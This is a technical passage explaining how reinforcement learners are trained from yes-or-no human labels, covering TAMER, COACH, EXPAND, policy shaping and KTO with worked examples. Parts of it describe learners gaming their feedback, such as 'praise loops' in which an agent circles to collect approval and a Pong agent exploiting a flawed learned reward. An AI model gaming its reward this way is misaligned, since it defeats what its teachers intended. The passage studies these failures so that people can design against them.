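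P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

If the predicted rewards total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the model gives a 73% probability that the teacher will choose the first. If the teacher chooses the second, training lowers the predicted rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. The researchers also assume that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the predicted probability for either clip at 95%.

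The same idea works for labels. White and colleagues have a formula for any number of classes, and with two classes it simplifies to

P("good") = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − B)))

Here R is the clip's predicted total, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and B is the boundary between bad and good. The constant k reflects how noisy the labels are. The method sets B so that the share of clips above it matches the share the teacher called good. Apart from k, this is the comparison formula with B in place of the second clip, so a label works like a comparison with an imaginary clip that is barely good enough.

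The reward model can score clips that no person has seen, so the teacher needs to label only a small fraction of the learner's behaviour, which was less than 1% in the 2017 experiments. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and the labelling for a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the original reward functions. Seven Atari games were harder, and the results after 5,500 comparisons were mixed. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

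A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour the teacher has never judged. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. The agent can exploit a mistake in a learned reward just as it can in a written one, but the teacher can respond by judging the new behaviour.

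### Asking about one quality at a time

A yes-or-no answer is also more informative when the question is narrower. If someone calls a chatbot's answer bad, the label doesn't show whether it was inaccurate, confusing or too long. In reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA attach each label to a named principle, for example "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no".

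The researchers could not find any existing data in this form, so they made it from comments of 50 to 250 words that more than 7,000 people had written on language models' answers. A language model extracted principles from the comments, decided whether each answer satisfied them, and quoted the supporting words. The researchers then kept only the principles on which different annotators' comments closely matched, which reduced the number from about 1.2 million to roughly 100,000.

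They trained reward models on these labels and on two alternatives, then tested how well the models could pick the better of two answers. The scores below are percentages on two public benchmarks.

| Training data and question asked in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between answers | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no on overall helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no on many principles, tested with a suitable principle for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
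| Yes or no on many principles, tested only on accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |

Named principles worked best, but on JudgeBench their advantage over a simple helpfulness label disappeared when the researchers used accuracy as the principle for every question. So someone has to decide which quality matters for each kind of question, which brings back some of the work of designing a reward function.

The researchers also trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, with RLBFF. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the comparison-based reward model raised it to 47.5. But the RLBFF reward model reasoned step by step before each verdict and used far more computation, so the named principles may not account for the whole difference.

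These results show that narrow yes-or-no labels can be useful for training, but not that people find them easy to give, because the annotators wrote whole paragraphs and a language model produced the labels.

### Quick to give, hard to get right

The workload studies measured how long people took or how hard the work felt, which doesn't guarantee that their judgements were correct. The crowdworkers in the study by Yu and colleagues judged one of the simplest tasks a robot can do, yet they contradicted their own labels on almost a quarter of the repeated clips. If every label had the same consistency C and errors were independent, two labels for the same clip would agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². An agreement rate of 76.3% would then mean a C of about 0.86. The true figure could be lower, because someone who makes the same mistake twice still agrees with themselves.

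People can disagree even on a narrow question. Wang and colleagues asked three volunteers to check whether 126 of the extracted principles, each with its yes-or-no answer, matched the annotators' original comments. Each volunteer finished in less than an hour, but their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement).

How much the teacher sees also matters. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained by Christiano and colleagues on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. On the simulated robots, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per second of video, and they took longer to judge.

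Judging long or specialised work properly can take much longer than pressing a button. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and each takes a minute to check. A teacher who finds a mistake in step 8 can label the proof "wrong" after eight minutes, but a teacher who finds no mistakes has to check all 50 steps before calling it "right" with confidence. Approving the proof after a quick glance takes seconds and produces the same "right" label.

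Experts can also approve faulty work after a deliberate review, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. A learner can make the judge's task harder by producing work that looks right but isn't (see the section on patterned errors).

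## Turning a label into a number to maximise

Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn from numbers, so researchers usually write "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1. An algorithm can add this number to the task's reward, use it to predict what the teacher will approve of, or treat it as an estimate of the advantage. The same labels can teach a learner to finish a task or to put off finishing it, depending on how the algorithm uses them.

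In an invented task, a robot stands on a platform beside its charging dock. Moving forward takes it to the dock, which earns 1 point from the task's reward function and ends the attempt. If the robot steps off the platform onto the floor, it needs two moves to get back, one to the foot of a ramp and one up it. It can also wait on the floor or at the foot of the ramp. The teacher labels every move that leads towards the dock "right" and every other move "wrong".

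On its first attempt, the robot steps off, goes to the ramp, climbs it and moves forward to the dock, so its labels are −1, +1, +1 and +1. In the calculations below, every estimate starts at 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. The learning rate α, which sets how far new evidence moves an estimate, is 0.5.

### Adding labels to the reward

Thomaz and Breazeal added human feedback to the reward of a learner in a virtual kitchen. According to Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, that learner maximised the discounted total of the person's feedback and the environment's reward. It used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the action value Q for every action in every state. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, gets r from the task and h from the teacher, and arrives in state s′. The update is

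Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available in the new state.

After the first attempt, the robot's estimates are correctly negative for stepping off the platform (−0.5) and positive for going to the ramp (0.5), climbing it (0.5) and moving forward (1.0). The estimate for moving forward is the highest because the task and the teacher each gave 1 point for it.

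But each estimate also includes later labels. If the robot sometimes steps off again as it practises, the praise for climbing back gradually raises the estimated value of stepping off. Stepping off and climbing back once earns −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71 points, and repeating this forever earns 2.62. Moving forward earns 2 points and ends the attempt. A robot that maximises the total will therefore step off and climb back indefinitely, even though the teacher has labelled every move correctly. To prevent this, the engineer would have to raise the reward for reaching the dock from 1 to more than 1.62 points, or to more than 31.7 if the discount factor were 0.99.

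This is a *praise loop*, also called a positive reward cycle. It resembles the faulty bonus in the section on written rewards. It arises because a teacher's praise, unlike a potential-based bonus, doesn't have to cancel out when the learner returns to where it started. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report that treating human feedback as a reward often produces such loops, citing Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis and a 2015 paper by Ho and others. They also mention two projects that had some success with the approach, one training the controller of a prosthetic arm and the other a program that took part in an online chat room.

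Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) seem to contradict this in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They argue that Q-learning will learn exactly the teacher's intended policy if it gets 1 for each right action and 0 for each wrong one. A learner that follows the intended policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each wrong action removes a term from the sum.

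The argument works only if the praise never ends. In the dock task, with labels of 1 and 0 and no reward from the task itself, moving forward earns 1 point and then nothing, because the attempt ends when the robot docks, while circling is worth 6.31. If the attempt continued and the teacher kept approving of the robot for staying at the dock, moving forward would be worth 10, more than circling.

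Another remedy is to write "right" as 0 and "wrong" as −1. An agent that circles then loses 1 point per lap, and no policy can score higher on the labels than one that never makes a mistake. However, the learner can no longer distinguish an approved move from one the teacher didn't label.

A teacher who expected the learner to add up the feedback could choose the numbers accordingly. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people do this in a virtual animal-training task. They compared a model in which teachers expect the learner to maximise its total reward with one in which teachers expect it to treat feedback as a comment on the action. The second model was supported both when people gave feedback on isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later contrasted the same two accounts in *People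 Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, and Shah and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people do not typically give feedback as a step-by-step reward. Praise loops are therefore a likely result of ordinary teaching, and asking teachers to be more careful would not easily prevent them.

### Predicting approval with TAMER

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, avoided praise loops by making the learner ignore all later approval. TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It discards the task's reward and fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the teacher's feedback on action a in state s. In its simplest form, the update is

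Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

The learner then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. After the first attempt at the dock task, the predicted approval is −0.5 for stepping off and 0.5 for each of the other three moves. With more labels, these values approach −1 and +1. Praise for climbing the ramp does not affect the estimate for stepping off, so the robot has no reason to circle.

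A learner that looks only one step ahead normally plans poorly, because the benefits of many good moves come later. Knox and Stone assume that the teacher's labels already take later consequences into account, so a learner that added up later labels would count those consequences twice. The assumption also turns the problem into *supervised learning*, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples, so the learner doesn't need to work out which of many past actions produced a delayed reward.

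According to Knox and Stone, TAMER also needs little random experimentation. If the robot repeats a bad move, the teacher's "wrong" labels lower that move's predicted approval until the robot predicts more approval for another move and tries it. The learner does not count silence as a label, because the teacher may have looked away or may have stopped teaching because they are satisfied.

#### From the table to Tetris

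A separate estimate for every state and action works for a platform and a ramp but not for Tetris, where blocks of different shapes fall onto a board 10 squares wide and 20 high. The player tries to complete horizontal lines, which then disappear. In the 2008 experiments, the learner chose where each piece landed. It described a placement by how much it changed features such as the height of each column and the number of holes, which are empty squares with a block somewhere above them. The predicted approval is a weighted sum of these changes, and after each label every weight moves by

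wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (h − predicted approval) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the change in feature i. Suppose all weights are 0, α is 0.1, and a placement creates two holes without changing any other feature. A "wrong" label moves the weight for holes to −0.2. The learner now expects disapproval of any placement that creates holes, including on boards that neither it nor the teacher has seen.

Nine people trained Tetris learners, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game, the learners completed an average of about 66 lines. The closest competitor Knox and Stone found that learned without a teacher completed 5 lines in its third game and reached 50 lines after about 120 games. However, each person had two practice runs before the one that counted, so the figure of three games leaves out some of the human effort.

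Human labels produced a moderately good Tetris player very quickly, but the learners stopped improving early. Most people had given up teaching by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think their learner could get any better. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects whole policies, took much longer to train but played far better, clearing about 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Knox and Stone suspect that small, fixed-size updates limited their learner, and that a weighted sum of features may be too simple to represent a person's approval even where it can represent an excellent policy.

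#### Crediting a late button press

The Tetris learner placed less than one piece per second, so people could label each placement. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone also tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has already taken another action by the time someone presses a button.

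TAMER therefore divides each label among recent actions according to how likely it is that the teacher was reacting to each one. The designer chooses a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an action and the button press. An action that lasted from t₂ to t₁ seconds before the press gets a share of the credit equal to

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₁ to t₂

For Mountain Car, the researchers assumed that every reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. An action that ended just as the teacher pressed the button gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it, which lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press, gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each. TAMER averages the features of these actions, weighted by credit, then updates its model as if the teacher had labelled the average.

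Nineteen people trained the car. For the first five attempts, their learners reached the goal sooner on average than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tuned for 20 attempts, and after that the two were about equal. Learners with the five worst teachers did somewhat worse than the algorithm. The four people without a computer science background did as well as or slightly better than the other fifteen.

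### Judging against current behaviour with COACH

TAMER is built on the assumption that a given action in a given state will get roughly the same feedback each time, which would give it a stable target to learn. Knox and Stone doubted this. They expected teachers to raise their standards as the learner improved, so they chose a model that could adjust continually. MacGlashan and colleagues based their algorithm on this changing standard.

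The researchers first tested whether people's judgements depend on how the learner has been behaving. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they moved a slider that ran from punishments such as scolding to rewards such as praise, and the researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50. The researchers had programmed the dogs' behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, each dog either ran across the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third, every dog took the roundabout route.

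| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the first step of the third round |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish the same step when it wasn't. With two buttons, the first group would mostly have pressed "right" and the other groups "wrong". Likewise, the advantage of the detour in the Pac-Man example at the start fell from +93.7 to −12.1 as the learner improved.

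The advantage is therefore a plausible model of human feedback, but the experiment's results don't match it closely. An action that the learner always takes has an advantage of 0, so the dogs that kept taking the roundabout route should have received neutral feedback. Instead they received −18.3, which did not differ significantly from the feedback for dogs whose behaviour had got worse. People seem to have compared the dog with both its past behaviour and the best route.

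#### A person in place of the critic

Many reinforcement learning algorithms have two parts. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* uses the rewards to estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, removes the critic and puts the teacher's feedback in its place. The update is a *policy gradient*, a small change to the policy's parameters θ in the direction that makes good actions more likely:

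Δθ = α × h × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to increase it. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent updating common actions more often than rare ones.

Suppose the robot has a preference number for each move and chooses between two moves with probabilities proportional to exp(preference). A label then changes the chosen move's preference by α × h × (1 − π(s, a)) and the other move's by the same amount in the opposite direction. The robot starts with a 50% chance of either move. On its first attempt, a "wrong" for stepping off raises the probability of moving forward from the platform to 62%. The next two labels raise the probabilities of going to the ramp and of climbing it to 62% each. When the robot moves forward from the platform and gets a "right", the probability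 of that move rises to 71%.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The teacher can't calculate the exact advantage without knowing the learner's policy, so in practice the teacher estimates the advantage by watching the learner. A button also records only whether the advantage is positive or negative. For the improved Pac-Man learner, the detour loses about 12 points and walking into the ghost loses 1,010, but the teacher would give both −1.

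Advantages prevent praise loops in a different way from TAMER's short-sightedness. Once the robot reliably climbs the ramp, climbing has an advantage of 0 because it is the robot's normal behaviour, so a teacher who judges by the advantage stops praising it. Stepping off still gets a negative label, and no later praise makes up for it. When the policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage.

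#### Two minutes with a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers taught it with a game controller that had buttons for +1, +4 and −1. COACH credited each press to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. It also credited the actions leading up to that one through an *eligibility trace*, a running record of past choices in which each choice's weight shrinks by a factor λ at every step.

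For the +1 and −1 buttons, λ was 0.95, so a choice kept 36% of its weight after two thirds of a second. For the +4 button, λ was 0.9999, so a choice kept 70% of its weight after two minutes. The teacher could therefore use +1 to approve a recent movement and +4 to approve a long sequence.

The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it was close. For the fourth, the teacher separately taught the robot to approach and leave the ball and a cylinder, and the robot then went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the teacher used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the lure.

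TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined several lessons. It also tended to forget, and the researchers built a test that reliably showed why. They used many quick presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the teacher rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward.

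In TAMER's update, weak praise can lower an estimate. Suppose the predicted feedback is 4 for staying still, because of the many earlier presses, and 3 for moving forward. A single +1 for staying still changes its prediction to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, which is lower than the prediction for moving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive label makes the labelled action more likely. The robot trials had only one teacher, who knew the algorithm well, so they don't show how often weak praise would lower an estimate with ordinary users.

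### Neural networks and later versions

Early versions of both algorithms relied on features that engineers chose, such as column heights in Tetris or the amount of pink in each part of the TurtleBot's camera image. Deep TAMER (2018) and Deep COACH replaced the simple models built on these features with deep neural networks, which can learn useful features directly from images. The Deep COACH paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), keeps COACH's assumption that human feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage, meaning that its errors average to zero. The section on random errors covers its results with noisy labels.

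TAMER+RL learns from both the teacher's feedback and the environment's reward, which TAMER had left out. DQN-TAMER adds deep neural networks to this combination. Knox and Stone also tried having a TAMER learner plan ahead to maximise the sum of its predicted feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues note that this requires a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of the task, where praise loops arise.

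Like TAMER, the method of Christiano and colleagues first fits a model to people's judgements, but its learner adds up the predicted rewards and so can take more distant consequences into account. TAMER is still used, for example in the 2023 experiment where a robot arm learned to press a button.

EXPAND, the system in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021), learns action values from the environment's reward and uses each label to correct the order of those values, rather than adding the label to the reward. If the teacher calls an action "good", training penalises the learner for valuing any other action more highly. If the teacher calls the learner's highest-valued action "bad", training pushes its value towards a target a fixed margin below the value of the next best action. Suppose the robot values stepping off at 0.8 and moving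 forward at 0.6, and the margin is 0.1. A "bad" label for stepping off then produces a penalty of 0.8 − (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.3, which disappears as soon as moving forward has the higher value.

Teachers using EXPAND also mark the parts of the image that matter for the decision, and the system blurs the rest to create extra training examples. Guan and colleagues report that these explanations reduced the human feedback needed by more than 30% on a simple taxi game and four Atari games. Like TAMER and unlike COACH, EXPAND assumes the label does not depend on how well the learner currently plays.

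### When the teacher breaks the assumption

Each algorithm needs a different kind of teacher. Adding labels to the reward assumes that the teacher has chosen numbers that give the intended behaviour the highest total. TAMER needs a teacher who considers the consequences of each action and applies a fairly steady standard. COACH works best when the teacher judges each action against the learner's current ability and stops praising behaviour the learner already performs reliably.

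MacGlashan and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions fail, using scripted teachers on an 8-by-5 grid. The learner had to get from one corner to another without crossing the six squares directly between them. One teacher gave only the task's rewards, +5 at the goal and −1 on a forbidden square. The second also gave +1 for every move that matched the best policy. The third gave the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination 99 times, with COACH crediting only the latest action.

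| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Did poorly |
| Praise for each best move | Did poorly because of praise loops | Did best | Did almost as well as TAMER |
| Advantage | Was slow, and 14% of runs still did poorly after 100 attempts | Did badly at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

Praise loops arise because they are worth more to the learner than completing the safe route. With the Q-learning discount factor of 0.99 used here, feedback on the nine-move safe route is worth 12 or 13 points, depending on whether the last move earns the extra +1 as well as the +5. A learner that alternates for ever between a good move and a step back gets +1 every other move, which is worth about 50 points.

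TAMER learned poorly from the task rewards because it never connects the +5 at the goal with the earlier moves that led to it. A teacher who says nothing until the robot reaches its dock would cause the same problem, since the robot would learn to move forward from the platform but nothing about the ramp. COACH also learned poorly until the researchers added an eligibility trace with λ = 0.9. It then learned to behave reasonably, though more slowly than Q-learning.

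The comparison favours COACH in one respect, because no human teacher could supply exact advantages. Shah and colleagues also got a different result for Q-learning, which performed well on a ten-by-ten grid whether it learned from task rewards, right-or-wrong labels or advantages, although they ran each algorithm only ten times. Whether a learner that adds up labels falls into a praise loop therefore depends on the details of the task and the training.

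An eligibility trace can bring praise loops back into COACH if the teacher judges by a fixed standard. In the dock task with λ = 0.95, stepping off gets −1 from its own label, then +0.95, +0.90 and +0.86 from the praise for the next three moves. Its total credit is +1.71, compared with +1 for moving forward from the platform, so the update strengthens the mistake. If the labels were exact advantages, the later ones would average zero, because an advantage compares each action with the learner's own average.

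Shah and colleagues also found that COACH fails to discount later feedback. In their example, one move earns 4 points immediately and 10 on the next step, while the alternative earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor below 0.6, the alternative is better, but COACH favours the first move, which totals 14. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, and they prove that it converges with task rewards, right-or-wrong labels and advantages. For labels, the proof again relies on praise that never ends. E-COACH maximises the discounted sum of the labels, so in a task that ends at the dock, an agent trained with it has the same incentive to circle as one trained with Q-learning.

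## Reading a label as a statement about the behaviour

Praise loops arise when a learner treats labels as rewards to collect. Griffith and colleagues treat a label as evidence. A "right" raises the learner's estimate of the probability that the action was the best one in that state, but adds no reward. They call this approach *policy shaping* and their algorithm *Advise*. TAMER and COACH turn each label into a number whose size somebody has to choose, whereas Advise needs only an estimate of the consistency C, the probability that a label is correct.

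### From labels to a probability

Suppose an action is either good or bad, and the learner initially gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If the action is good, the teacher says "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C. If it is bad, the two probabilities swap. The probability of a particular series of r "right" and w "wrong" labels is therefore

- C^r × (1 − C)^w if the action is good
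- (1 − C)^r × C^w if the action is bad

By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the action is good is the first expression divided by the sum of the two. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Dividing everything by C^w × (1 − C)^w gives

P(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For Δ = 3 and C = 0.8, the probability that the action is good is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 0.985. With C = 0.55, the same three labels give only 0.646. Each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by C / (1 − C), which is 4 for the better teacher and 1.22 for the worse one, so about seven labels from the worse teacher match one from the better. At C = 0.5 the probability stays at 1/2, and below 0.5 a "right" counts against the action.

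The formula assumes that, before any labels arrive, the action is as likely to be good as bad. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) calls this a uniform prior. If exactly one of four moves is best, a starting probability of 1/4 makes more sense. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) uses one divided by the number of actions. Starting from 1/4, one "right" at C = 0.8 raises the probability to 57%, compared with 80% under the even prior.

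Because Griffith and colleagues assume one best action per state, a label for one action is also evidence about the others. The probability of action a is then proportional to

C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j)

This amounts to giving each action a weight of (C / (1 − C))^Δ and dividing each weight by the total. On its first attempt at the dock task, the robot received one "wrong" for stepping off the platform and one "right" for moving forward. At C = 0.8 the weights are 1/4 and 4, so moving forward has a probability of 94%.

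The learner keeps a separate count for each action in each state, so praise for climbing the ramp doesn't make stepping off look better. The same is true in TAMER.

### Combining labels with experience

Advise works alongside an algorithm that learns from the environment's reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. The learner repeatedly draws a random value for every action from these distributions and counts how often each action comes out highest. The resulting shares form a policy, π_R. The labels give a second policy, π_F, and the learner multiplies the two:

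π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a)

The symbol ∝ means that the learner rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the dock robot's experience gives moving forward a 30% chance of being the best move and stepping off 70%. The teacher has said "right" three times for moving forward and has never labelled stepping off. At C = 0.8 the products are 0.3 × 0.985 and 0.7 × 0.015, so the labels outweigh the robot's experience and it moves forward 96% of the time. At C = 0.55 the products are 0.3 × 0.646 and 0.7 × 0.354, so the same labels don't outweigh its experience and it moves forward only 44% of the time.

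Multiplication is the correct way to combine the two sources if their errors are independent and the uncertainty estimate for each is accurate. In Bayesian Q-learning, the estimated uncertainty tends to shrink too soon. Griffith and colleagues corrected this with an exploration setting that they tuned by hand for each game, so the complete learner has more parameters than the single one in Advise.

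### A scripted teacher in two games

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on the small Pac-Man game and on a version of Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road on a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The frog earns 500 points for crossing, loses 500 for colliding with a car or falling into the water, and loses 1 for each time step. It can move in four directions or stay where it is.

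When a state had several equally good moves, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one, so that the assumption of a single best move held. They varied the consistency C and the probability L that the scripted teacher labels a move.

"Policy Shaping: Integrating Human Feedback with Reinforcement Learning" compared Advise with three methods that convert a "right" into a positive number and a "wrong" into the negative of that number. Each of the three also has a setting for how much the feedback influences the agent, which rises when a label arrives and fades otherwise.

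- *Reward shaping* adds the weighted number to the game's reward.
- *Action biasing* leaves the reward alone and adds the weighted number to the action values only when the learner chooses a move.
- *Control sharing* sometimes takes the move with the best labels and otherwise follows the policy learned from reward. The influence setting determines how often it follows the labels.

The table shows average results from 500 runs of 300 games each. The scores measure total reward relative to the same learner without a teacher. Zero means the labels made no difference, a negative score means they did harm, and 1 is the maximum possible.

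| Labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always given, always correct (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Always given, barely better than chance (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Rare, always correct (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
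| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The original table swaps the values of L and C for the second and third conditions. The settings here follow the paper's text and graphs.)

Advise had the highest average in six of the eight comparisons. Its main strength was avoiding harm from unreliable labels. When only 55% of labels were correct, it did about as well as a learner with no teacher, while control sharing did far worse in Pac-Man because it kept acting on the labels.

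Action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man with moderate labels, 0.25 against 0.13. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gives labels more influence than is warranted, but that labelling half the moves was enough for this extra influence to help push the agent towards the goal. Reward shaping also had a slightly higher average than Advise in this case, although its results varied widely. Action biasing's small lead in Frogger at C = 0.55 is within the variation between runs.

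Advise had an advantage in the comparison because the researchers gave it the true consistency in every condition. They tuned the rival methods on perfect labels and kept those settings in the other conditions. To check how much this mattered, they tried counting each label as more points in action biasing. A value of 1,000 helped in Pac-Man with moderate labels, but at C = 0.55 it pushed the learner far below the baseline, and the best value was zero. The best value therefore depends on the consistency, which action biasing cannot directly take into account.

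The influence setting also depends on the size of the game. In a six-by-six Frogger with four cars and 33,360 states, Advise still learned faster than the baseline with the same estimate of C. The other methods had almost no effect, because the influence of their labels faded too quickly for a game that takes much longer to learn.

Griffith and colleagues also ran into endless loops with reward shaping. In Frogger, any reward value above 1 for a label could trap the learner in a loop when labels were rare or unreliable, so they had to use 1. In Pac-Man, the player's character sometimes moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the approaching ghost forced it to move on, which partly explains reward shaping's decent scores in that game.

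### Assuming the wrong consistency

Nobody knows C in advance when real people give the labels. Griffith and colleagues kept the true value at 0.8, with labels on half the moves, and set Advise's estimate to 0.55, 0.8 or 1. With an estimate of 0.55, Advise made little use of the information in the labels and did little better than a learner without a teacher. An estimate of 1 slightly improved learning in both games.

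They warn that overestimating C can produce a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. As the estimate approaches 1, the learner prefers the move with the highest Δ. If the teacher mistakenly marks the best move "wrong", the learner turns to other moves until the teacher has marked those "wrong" too. This happens quickly if the teacher labels every second move, but it can take a very long time if the teacher labels only every hundredth.

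Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate C during training by checking the labels against the learner's experience. Suppose that, based on this experience, a move has a 90% chance of being best, and the teacher has marked it "right" once and "wrong" three times. The expected share of correct labels is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) / 4, or 0.3. The learner uses this value to revise its belief about the move, recalculates C, and repeats until the estimate settles. It then averages over the states it visits.

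On the same small Pac-Man game, eight scripted teachers had consistencies (C) spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each labelled 20% of the moves. The learner's estimates of C converged to the true values, and it did better than a learner that used C = 0.8 for everyone. A single teacher with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because a learner with an accurate estimate of C can reverse the labels of a teacher who is usually wrong. Fixing the estimate at 0.8 severely reduced performance when that value was wrong.

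Erskine and colleagues add a way to use fewer labels. After each attempt, the learner requests labels only for the actions whose estimated quality is most uncertain. In preliminary experiments with scripted teachers, this sped up learning in most of the tasks, which included Pac-Man and a simulation of blood glucose control in type 1 diabetes.

### States the teacher has never labelled

Like TAMER's separate estimates, separate counts are of little use to a robot arm with continuously varying joint angles, which may never be in exactly the same position twice. Wei and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate y, the probability that an action is good, from the labels given in other states. They build the consistency into the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a "right" label, it is

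loss = −log(yC + (1 − y)(1 − C))

If the network gives a good action a probability of only 0.1, a loss that treats every label as correct is −log 0.1, or 2.3. With C = 0.75, the loss is 1.2, and it can't exceed 1.39 even if the probability falls to zero, so a single mistaken label has limited influence.

Wei and colleagues compared their method with DQN-TAMER on a simulated arm that had to reach a target, using a scripted teacher. When 75% of the labels were correct and each method had its best settings, their method collected 14.2% more reward than DQN-TAMER. With perfect labels, the difference was not significant. With 60% correct labels and settings chosen at random, both methods averaged slightly less reward than a learner without a teacher, but only DQN-TAMER's shortfall was significant. Wei and colleagues gave their method the true value of C throughout.

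### Language models and unpaired answers

The same problem is larger for a language model, because it rarely writes exactly the same answer twice. It also usually learns from comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a common method, takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A user's thumbs-down on a single answer does not provide the pair that DPO needs.

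Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a model on single answers that someone has marked desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for answer y to prompt x is

loss = λ − v(x, y)

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer

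v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable answer

- **r** is log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It compares the probability that the model being trained writes the answer with the probability under a frozen reference model, usually its own starting point. It is 0 at the start, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
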